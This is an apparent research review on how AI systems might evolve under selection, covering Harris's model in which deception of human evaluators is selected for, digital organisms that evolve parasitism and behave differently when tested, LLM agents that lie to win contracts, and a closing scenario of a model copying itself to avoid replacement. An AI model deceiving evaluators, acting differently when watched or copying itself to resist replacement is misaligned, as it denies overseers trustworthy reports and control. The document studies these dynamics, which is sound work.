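In this model, fitness does not have to rise. If each program can propose only one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than the last, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness falls forever. An intelligent designer could produce a worse successor by mistake, or accept one as a step towards a better design.

One remedy is to require every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. Harris proves that long-run growth per generation is then at least η times the highest fitness any program in the tree can reach. This guarantee is weak. If η is 10 per cent and the highest reachable fitness is 5, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5, so the population could still halve every generation.

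Locking is a stronger remedy. It requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only exact copies. A good design then survives even if all its other descendants fail. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. Eventually almost every program is a locked copy, so most redesign stops.

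The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does part of this job by keeping old agents available. But those agents aren't locked, since an agent changes its code whenever the system picks it as a parent.

Without an upper limit on fitness, locking guarantees much less. A new program might be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though most of those offspring don't work. If this keeps happening, failures can repeatedly make up a large share of the population. And if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, high average fitness doesn't make the population safe.

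### Selecting for deception

The model bears on the dispute about tameness because deception can evolve in it even though people control reproduction. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who evaluate it. The two parts evolve independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both.

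Suppose capability can add up to 3 to a program's fitness and deception up to 1. A fully capable, honest program has a fitness of 3, and an equally capable but fully deceptive one has 4. If both leave exact copies, the deceptive program's descendants outnumber the honest one's by about 18 to 1 after ten generations. Because a program can be both capable and deceptive, greater capability doesn't displace deception.

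In the model, a small net reward for deception is enough, given time. But that reward is an assumption of the model, not a result, and Boudry disputes it.

Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgement. Programs might still find loopholes in the tests, but they would no longer gain by fooling people. However, people also want AI systems to be honest and considerate, and it is hard to write an automatic test for either.

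Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a good deal. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or respond to what people and other programs do. They also can't merge or borrow code, although developers on Hugging Face merge models and companies copy one another's methods. With borrowing, a failing lineage could recover by taking a design from a successful one, and the rule that exponents never rise might no longer hold. The main results also describe what happens after unlimited generations, so a regulator can't use them to predict whether trouble will come after ten generations or ten thousand.

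### Checking for evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of each AI system whether it can "become a lineage", in addition to asking how capable it is. Their proposed assessment covers five properties. Applied to the two best-documented cases, it gives roughly this:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Open models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | Yes, in an isolated environment | No, people post them |
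| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, in code | Yes, in weights |
| Generates variants | Rewrites its own code | Developers fine-tune and merge |
| Faces selection | Yes, on coding tests | Probably, through developers' choices |
| Can act on the outside world | Very little | Depends on who runs it |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has four of the five properties, yet its researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour. Counting properties therefore isn't a good measure of danger. Access to the outside world probably matters most, because it determines whether people can still stop the loop.

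Rana and Singh also propose conditions for releasing high-impact agents. For instance, an agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers must be able to revoke every variant and must test beforehand that shutdown works. These rules are clear, but they don't specify how much heredity or variation is too much, as a threshold for evolvability would need to.

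They also propose that developers keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, add-ons to the weights, merged models and several other components. Documentation on Hugging Face gets shorter with each generation, which suggests that developers won't keep these records well unless someone requires it. The list also omits training data written by other models, so a regulator who followed it exactly would miss how the fondness for owls passed from one model to another.

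### People and AI as one evolving unit

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the evolving unit could be a person and an AI system together, rather than an AI system alone. Evolution has merged separate organisms before. The cells of all animals and plants descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe, one of which became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies energy.

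In Rainey's example, society requires everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device receives a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. Children then inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes. If some combinations of genes and AI led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the combination.

An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside arrangement can make two partners evolve as a unit before they depend on each other. Researchers mixed red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half the mixtures and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. Both colours persisted when the researchers instead kept the mixtures closest to half red and half green. Rainey calls such an arrangement ecological scaffolding,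 and laws or customs could likewise make people and their devices evolve as a unit.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes today's language models as "persistence without descent", because companies retrain and update them but the models don't reproduce. This description fits a chatbot that its company keeps updating under the same name, but it fits open models less well, since a parent model and a child model derived from it exist side by side on Hugging Face and both can have further descendants.

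Human generations take decades, so inherited devices would evolve far more slowly than software. Businesses could evolve faster. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that they could if AI systems came to hold a company's routines, knowledge and training methods. Somebody could copy such a system to another city and recruit new staff, creating a new company much like the old one. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that spread most reliably, and those businesses would tend to keep the employees who followed the AI's routines.

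An AI system that evolved in this way might serve its company faithfully and still be bad for the people who worked there. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, which is essential to the cell but has lost most of its genes and works under the control of the nucleus. Having created AI would not protect humans, because selection would act on the combination of humans and AI regardless of which came first.

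Rainey calls this analysis speculative. If companies started to spread by copying their AI, researchers could test the analysis by checking whether each new company was more like the one it came from than like its competitors.

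## What selection has done to programs and language models in experiments

The biologist Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, let computer programs evolve in order to compare life on Earth with something unrelated to it. His system, Tierra, began with a single program of 80 instructions, which he wrote himself and which could only copy itself.

The copies took turns using the processor, and they soon filled 80 per cent of a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The system then started deleting programs, mostly those that were old or had made many errors. It also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. Ray gave the programs no task and no score to maximise. He confined them to a simulated computer because he thought that code evolving on real machines might be hard to eradicate.

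### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

A single flipped bit was enough to produce one kind of parasite. Each program measured its own length by looking for a marker at its end. The flipped bit made a marker in the middle look like the end marker, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could still reproduce because Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code.

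Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes the arms race that followed. Hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and then parasites of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome it. Next came programs that took over parasites, so that a parasite running their code copied them. These programs drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Smaller programs then evolved in that population that could reproduce only beside others of their kind. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions got between these neighbours and took control of the processor as it passed from one to the next.

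Hendrycks would expect this when nobody controls reproduction, and it happened in programs far too simple to intend anything. In later work that supports the result, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites appear inevitable in evolving populations of replicators. Tierra also produced cooperation, but only among near-identical programs, which fits Hendrycks's warning that kin selection would make AI systems loyal to their own copies.

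But Ray's settings mattered a lot. If he had stopped programs from running their neighbours' code, these parasites could not have reproduced. Giving every program an equal turn also favoured short programs, which need fewer steps to copy themselves. When he gave longer programs proportionally more time, their lengths stayed in the eighties for a long time, then jumped to between about 400 and 800. Ray also suspected that his training as an ecologist influenced which patterns he noticed.

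### Copying that nobody programmed

Ray wrote his first replicator by hand. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) started instead from 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in half. A program reproduced only if its code happened to overwrite its partner with a copy of itself.

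The researchers also divided the population into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to compute. Before a program could get a partner, the system tested it on a few inputs. A program that passed and ran quickly was almost certain to get a partner, while one that failed the test had a 30 per cent chance.

Copying and problem-solving both evolved, but at first they competed for space. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Replicators that needed only a few bytes later displaced them, which left room for code that solved problems. These compact replicators relied on an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When the researchers removed that instruction, a different compact replicator evolved, which copied one byte at a time in a loop. Someone who knew the selection pressures could have predicted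 a compact replicator without knowing which instruction it would use.

One side effect is relevant to the worry about AI systems that behave well only when tested. The researchers penalised programs for taking a long time over the test, but not for taking a long time to copy themselves. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that could usually distinguish the two situations, because one storage location held the test input during a test and always held zero during copying. These programs stopped early in the test and kept running otherwise. Stopping early was harmless, since they had already computed the right answer. Still, their behaviour came to depend on whether they were being tested, even though a 32-byte program can't have a motive to hide anything.

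### When stealing doesn't spread

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, September 2026), by a related team, added an instruction that let a program steal energy, though a fifth of whatever it took was lost. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used one unit per instruction. A program with more energy than its partner ran faster.

If copying uses 11 units and a theft takes 10, of which the thief keeps 8, two programs that don't steal gain 13 units each. A thief whose partner doesn't steal gains 21 and leaves the partner with 3, while two thieves gain 11 each. A program therefore gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but both gain less if both steal, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Stealing stayed rare even though the programs had no memory and met at random, so they could neither return favours nor seek out relatives.

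The team's explanation is that theft drains the energy both programs need for copying, so programs that steal often fail to finish a copy, while the others build up reserves. In one recorded encounter, a program with larger reserves outran a thief and overwrote it during the thief's attack.

The outcome also depended on when energy was measured. In a simplified model with fixed payoffs, thieves took over when energy after an encounter decided which partner reproduced, and cooperators took over when energy before the encounter decided it. A market that copies whichever agent has just made the most money resembles the rule that favored thieves.

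These results support cooperation only in a narrow sense. A program that never steals still reproduces by erasing its partner, so "cooperative" means only that it doesn't waste shared energy. Stealing also persisted, and when the researchers made it easier to evolve, about a fifth of programs still stole, on average. When some places supplied far more energy than others, randomly mixed populations collapsed into simpler programs with little energy, while populations whose members met only their neighbours did well.

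### A market for arithmetic

None of these programs contained a language model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues applied selection to populations of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

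Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other instead charged them one unit per token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. Agents went bankrupt when their balance fell below zero. To replace each bankrupt agent, the system picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

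The agents weren't told how the market paid, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't told the rules either, so any adaptation had to come from which prompts survived and from the rewriting model's tendencies.

To separate these two causes, the researchers added a neutral condition with no money. In each round, the system removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

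| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The two markets moved in opposite directions because of their prices. With a fine of 500, an agent has to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. An agent that was right 37 per cent of the time lost about 215 units per round and would probably go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the other market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent there still used 160 in the last round and was losing money, so the population would probably have kept changing if the experiment had continued.

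### What the neutral runs add

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral runs, about half as much as in the market that rewarded accuracy. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so it may have been chance, but a real effect can easily fall short of significance in ten runs. A model that has to vary a prompt may tend to add advice, such as telling the agent to check its work, which could raise accuracy even if every prompt had the same chance of survival.

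This would be a mutation bias. In the first market it would have acted in the same direction as selection, so selection can't explain the whole rise to 94 per cent. Final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the neutral runs, but token use was not. In the market that charged for tokens, any such bias worked against selection, which clearly overcame it. The fall to 10 per cent is therefore the most convincing evidence of selection in the experiment.

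### Why accuracy fell when only tokens cost money

Accuracy fell in the second market because it is correlated with token use, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and about as strong in the neutral runs, so it comes from the model and not from selection. A language model usually does long multiplication by writing out the steps, so it has to guess when prompted to be silent.

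In the first market, the evolved prompts included advice such as "Double-check your calculations". In the second, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Someone who knew how the model did arithmetic could have predicted the collapse, and could suggest preventing it by giving the agent a calculator. The agent could then be both brief and right, so charging for tokens should do much less harm. Other correlations may be harder to spot in advance. Pilgrim and colleagues mention that a model trained to write insecure code can start behaving badly in unrelated ways.

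Pilgrim and colleagues think the terse agents resemble the selfish systems Hendrycks describes, because the agents survived by collecting payment for useless answers. They were selfish in the biologist's sense, but the imaginary buyers paid for every answer, never checked one and couldn't switch to another seller.

Suppose the second market had also fined agents 500 for each wrong answer that a buyer caught. By a rough estimate, agents like the careful ones from the first market would then have lost less money than the terse ones only if buyers checked more than about two thirds of the answers. Careful agents use so many more tokens that, with only occasional checks, their savings on fines wouldn't cover the extra token expense.

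Boudry and Friederich could reasonably say that the experiment supports them, since whoever set the prices decided what evolved. But that control gives little comfort, because a buyer who wanted cheap, correct answers and charged only for tokens would have bred agents that were wrong nine times out of ten.

### One founder's descendants

Charging for tokens also eliminated most family lines. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from the same one of the original twenty, which never happened in the neutral runs. When a single founder takes over, anything else in its prompt can spread with the useful part. If the tersest founder also had an odd tone, its descendants might keep that tone even though it gave them no advantage.

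A forecaster who knew the prices could therefore have predicted with some confidence that the agents would be terse, but would have needed to know which founder would win to predict their other quirks.

### Generous and stingy populations

Pilgrim and colleagues added the neutral runs partly because an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had none. In that experiment, twelve agents played a game in which one agent could give some of its money to another, who received twice that amount. The two never met again, but donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. Everyone gained if everyone gave, but each agent did better by keeping its own money.

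After twelve rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The process ran for ten generations, and all agents in a population used the same underlying model. On average over five runs, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and changed little among those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rules were the same for all three, so knowing the incentives would not have been enough to predict the result.

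Selection may explain only part of the difference. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say this could be a mutation bias, but didn't test for it. The agents also knew the rules and that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

Newer models may cooperate more than older ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt tested. Aggressive strategies won 2 per cent of simulated contests with GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 14 per cent for an older OpenAI model, so a forecast based on the older model would already be out of date.

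The outcome of selection can also depend on which agents are compared, even when the models and the game stay the same. In the game studied in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a group must jointly raise enough money to avoid a likely loss, and members who contribute less keep more. When selection compared models only within one small group, it favoured the model that contributed least. At a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups selected in this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups of randomly chosen models. In larger populations, a different model won.

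### Deception after a single revision

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete for contracts. In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is cheap enough but needs 21 days, while the other can finish in time but charges at least $6,500. Neither can win honestly unless the client relaxes the deadline or the budget, and the client sees only what the bidders write.

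After a round of bidding, each agent reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions once. The paper calls this evolution, though each agent changed only during its own lifetime. It also describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once a population has adopted it. The experiment can't show this because it didn't involve a population.

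Most of the lying was also present before the revision. Even when their instructions didn't mention deception, agents told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before the revision and 90 to 98 per cent after it. But lies became more frequent within a session. For GPT-5, for example, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

Ying and colleagues also report that the revised agents won far more contracts, but those figures are hard to interpret. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the two competing bidders' win rates before the revision added up to at most 12 per cent, although the client was supposed to choose one of them.

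The study does show that agents whose job is to win often lie when nobody can check. This is closer to Boudry's point that models lie when the situation encourages it than to Hendrycks's argument about selection. But if clients then copied the winning agents, there would be plenty of deception for selection to act on.

### Same behaviour by different routes

In most of the experiments with real selection, populations reliably evolved whatever the environment rewarded, while the details varied from run to run. The replays with bacteria and Avida programs showed much the same pattern. Ray repeated one Tierra run, changing only the random seed. The programs always became shorter, but they got stuck at different lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions. When Cicala and colleagues ran their system with 100 seeds, compact replicators reliably replaced bulky ones, but solutions to a given hard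 polynomial descended from solutions to different easier problems in different runs. In the arithmetic markets, every population that paid fines for wrong answers ended up more accurate than any population that paid for tokens.

The donation game is the important exception. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the five populations became cooperative and two did not, although the model and the rules were identical. The three that succeeded had given away 50 per cent or more of their money in the first generation, while the other two had given away 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a certain amount of generosity at the start to become cooperative. Five runs are weak evidence for this, since the three most generous populations would be the three successes one time in ten by chance.

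Still, the donation game should be harder to predict, because an agent's earnings depend on how the others behave, which wasn't true in the arithmetic markets. Generosity benefits an agent only if enough others reward it, so a population can settle into either giving or hoarding. Early luck then decides the population's general character as well as its details. Trade, negotiation and competition among AI agents are more like the donation game.

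Separately evolved populations can become more alike even when their members affect one another. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete to crash one another in shared memory. Each new program had to beat all the earlier champions. Over many rounds, programs from separate runs behaved more alike and got better at beating human-written programs they had not faced before.

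A tiny change to the code could reverse the result of a battle between programs. But a simple statistical model given only the code could explain 46 per cent of the variation in how well programs did against a wide range of opponents. This comes close to being unpredictable in detail but predictable in character. The set-up contributed to the predictability, because old champions stayed in the competition, so each new one changed it less than the last, and because every run used a language model to write the variations.

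### Short runs in designed worlds

The arithmetic experiment was very short by evolutionary standards. The market that fined wrong answers replaced fewer than 20 agents in a typical run, which is less than one turnover of the population. The market that charged for tokens replaced about 50. Neither market ran long enough to produce an innovation that takes as long to evolve as citrate use did in Lenski's bacteria.

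The underlying model never changed either. Selection could find new prompts for Claude, but it couldn't produce anything Claude was unable to do. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the same limit. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) made small language models reproduce themselves. Each model wrote out a program that trained a new model to repeat that same program. In one lineage, 43 of 60 copies were exact, and the other 17 contained errors that stopped them from reproducing. When Hintze added comments that the computer ignored, a harmless misspelling passed to the next two generations.

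Selection improved these models only in the traits it acted on, and their other traits drifted. When the models copied and altered their weights directly, lineages broke down, stopped mutating or stalled after a small improvement. Hintze argues that because most mutations do harm, selection tends to lower the mutation rate, and software can lower its rate to zero, which no organism can do. A lineage that did so would stop evolving. Passing on a larger model's knowledge by teaching its offspring is still too expensive to be practical. These results count against an early takeover by self-reproducing models, but not against the evolution of prompts and code, which take almost no resources to copy.

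The researchers also built all of these environments, and small choices, such as letting programs run their neighbours' code or rewarding wrong answers, often decided the outcome. We can learn from the experiments what follows from a given rule, but not which rules real markets will have.

Finally, a model trained on human writing produced the variation in the arithmetic markets. The evolved prompts read like advice from a strict teacher or an impatient manager, but this may be because the model learned from human text, not because selection independently arrived at human-like advice. Such an experiment can't show how alien an evolved system would be without human text. Tierra is a better guide because its mutations were random, even though a person wrote its first program. In one long run, a program evolved that copied three instructions, instead of one, each time it checked whether it had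 finished. Programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling, because fewer checks save time. But Ray found the evolved code so jumbled that he thought a human would be very unlikely to write it that way.

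## How far machine cognition differs from human cognition now

As with the evolved prompts, any likeness between language models and people may come from the human text the models learned from. Comparing today's systems with people is still useful, because any AI lineage would start from systems like these. Representations are the easiest to compare, because researchers can look inside a network, and motives are the hardest.

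### Who is near whom

Each layer of a vision network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the photograph. Comparing two networks' lists number by number isn't useful, because one list may have 500 numbers and the other 4,000, and the third number in one doesn't correspond to the third number in the other.

Researchers therefore compare relations. They show both networks the same photographs and check whether the ones that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. This works for brains too, because a recording of someone's brain activity while they look at a photograph is also a list of numbers. One version, representational similarity analysis, came from neuroscience and compares the distances between all pairs of photographs. A simpler version uses only nearest neighbours. It finds the *k* closest photographs to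 each photograph in each network, and then

similarity = average share of the *k* neighbours that the two networks have in common.

If seven of the cat's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the cat scores 0.7. Unrelated networks score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of photographs. With ten neighbours and 1,001 photographs, the average is 0.01.

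### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues used measures like these to argue that networks become more alike as they grow larger and more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. They suggested that the networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the reasoning to people. If images, text and brain activity all reflect one underlying reality, whatever helps networks model that reality should also make their representations more like the brain's.

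*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two proposed reasons for convergence. The first is that training tends to find simple representations. The second is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, but one that also has to count legs and describe the room has fewer options. Minsky made a similar argument about arithmetic.

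*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the trend came from how researchers measured it. Measures that use all the distances give unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises as the lists of numbers get longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If each pair of unrelated layers independently had a 1 per cent chance of an impressive score, two 12-layer networks, which have 144 pairs, would produce at least one such score about 76 per cent of the time. Two 48-layer networks would almost always produce one. Large networks could therefore seem to converge just because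 they are large.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the photographs, so that the cat in one network might be paired with a bus in the other. They repeated the search for the best layers on the shuffled data and counted only similarity above the level found there. Most of the convergence in the global measures disappeared. Networks still placed the same items near each other, even across images and text, but the distances between those items did not match. The three researchers call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

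You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the global measures use them. So they built a global measure that ignores distances too. For each network, it joins all the items using links with the smallest possible total length, then it counts how many links two networks share. By this measure, more capable networks become more alike on a large scale. When the team also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend faded. The networks increasingly agree on which items sit next to each other, but not on the distances between them.

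This supports the view that minds will share general features, though less strongly than the original hypothesis did. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement among networks doesn't establish a single underlying reality, and that some of it may be spurious. A more serious problem for forecasting evolved AI is that people took the photographs and wrote the text used to train these networks. An image network and a language network may share no training data, yet both learn about things people chose to record, such as cats, chairs and faces. A network trained on the echoes that bats hear might represent quite different things as similar.

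According to Gröger and colleagues, the choice of measure can greatly change which networks look most brain-like. The earlier finding that better networks represent information more as brains do therefore needs the same kind of correction before it counts as strong evidence.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no human has. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An ape is bad at spelling, for example, and a person can't find prey by sensing electric fields in water. Because there are so many goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nobody can rank all minds on a single scale.

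They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us and strange to the degree that it doesn't, so a dog is more familiar than an octopus. In their view, AI is the strangest intelligence people have met because its architecture, environment and goals differ so much from ours. They expect it to become superhuman at some tasks while failing at others that seem obvious, without ever having roughly human abilities across the board.

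Researchers can make an image-labeling program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with critics who take these errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. They cite experiments in which the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see, and they compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

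This is a good argument against judging AI by one spectacular failure or success. It is less reliable as a forecast, because a difference in architecture needn't produce an equally large difference in abilities. Birds and mammals, for example, solve similar problems with differently organised brains. Particular AI weaknesses also tend not to last, so it is safer to predict that AI's abilities will be uneven than which ones will lag.

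*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) objects to the related phrase "alien intelligence" because it avoids most of the philosophical questions. Two systems can behave identically while using very different procedures, so behaviour alone can't establish whether a mind is alien. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this by distinguishing outward familiarity (acting like us) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mechanisms).

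### Problems that take longer

Reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, outwardly resemble people in that they tend to write more on problems that take people longer. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues compared how much the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote on seven kinds of problem with how long people took to solve them. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the average correlation was 0.57 among problems of the same kind and 0.97 between kinds, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

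Critics pointed out that models sometimes write at length about 2 + 2, so the length might be a habit. They also argued that the written steps might not be what produces the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports that objection, finding that rewarding only correct answers doesn't ensure that the steps matter. Another critic, Dujmović, argued that two things can perform alike without working alike. A bird and a car, for instance, both take longer over longer journeys.

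Hu and Wang tested two other models on six of the tasks. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation between tasks was about 0.89, though with only six points. They also made arithmetic harder in four ways, such as by adding a third number, and the models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit slowed people down when the sums were in numerals but had no clear effect when they were in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, which a general tendency to write a lot would not explain.

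Part of the match could come from question length, since longer questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length in a study of inference to the most likely explanation, and still found a strong relationship for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the same models.

Dujmović's objection still applies. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two, whoever does it, so the similarity may come from the problems themselves. If so, it is a good example of convergence in what minds do, but poor evidence that they do it in the same way.

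### The same mistakes in different models

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two systems think alike than shared correct answers, because there is often only one correct answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both fail a multiple-choice question. If there are three wrong options and the models pick among them at random, they should agree a third of the time. Models agreed more when they came from the same developer or used the same architecture, as shared descent would produce. They also agreed more when they were more accurate, but accurate models mostly fail on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible.

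*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all fifteen was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Hendrycks expects AI systems to stay varied partly because groups of different models tend to outperform their members, but this group did worse than its best member because the models often made the same mistakes.

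*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same size and any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. The three models were therefore worth about 1.2. Human forecasters usually have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier research that the paper cites, and at 0.2 three people would be worth about 2.1. The human figures come from other forecasting exercises, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

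None of this shows that the shared mistakes are unlike human ones. Law students may be drawn to the same wrong answer about Colombian law, and models could have learned the misconception from people who held it. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same questions and compare their wrong answers with the models'.

### Time is a river

Models also seem to give similar answers when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. It scored the similarity of any two answers by turning each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same company both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock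 Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues compared these similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes ordinary answers look uniform, because any two metaphors about time will share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity seems to be real.

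Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that metaphors about time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80 per cent mentioned a river, and the rest used many different images, including a sculptor and a pickpocket. Rewording the request made the answers more varied, which suggests that the models can produce other ideas but don't usually offer them.

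Neither team asked people for metaphors, so we don't know whether a thousand humans would give more varied ones. People compared time to a river long before computers existed, and the models presumably learned the comparison from them. Models may differ from people in how often they repeat the same idea. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also have become alike by training on shared data or on one another's output. Subliminal learning shows that model-written data can pass on unintended traits, especially between models with a common base.

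This kind of uniformity would also slow selection. If most models give the same answer, buyers who want a different one will be slow to find it unless somebody deliberately creates more variety.

### What behaviour shows about motives

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the search for language in apes, explains why it is hard to tell which goals a language model's behaviour consistently serves. Unlike a person, who has more or less one character, a model can play many. If a model lies when researchers cast it as an assistant at a struggling car company, the lie may reflect that role rather than a goal the model pursues consistently.

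*Lessons from a Chimp* also criticises researchers for describing models as having beliefs and intentions when the experiments support only weaker claims. In one study, models read transcripts and judged, better than chance, whether they came from a test, which the researchers called "evaluation awareness". The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked. It does not show that they notice tests unprompted, or that they use the skill for an end of their own.

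Researchers could look for stable goals in a model by changing its role while keeping the stakes the same. Suppose a model copies itself to another computer when it reads emails saying that a rival will replace it. They could repeat the test with the model cast as a dull scheduling program, or as a character who is looking forward to retirement, and remove anything that sounds like a thriller. If the copying stops, the original role and story probably prompted it. If it continues in every role, it counts as a motive in the behavioural sense.

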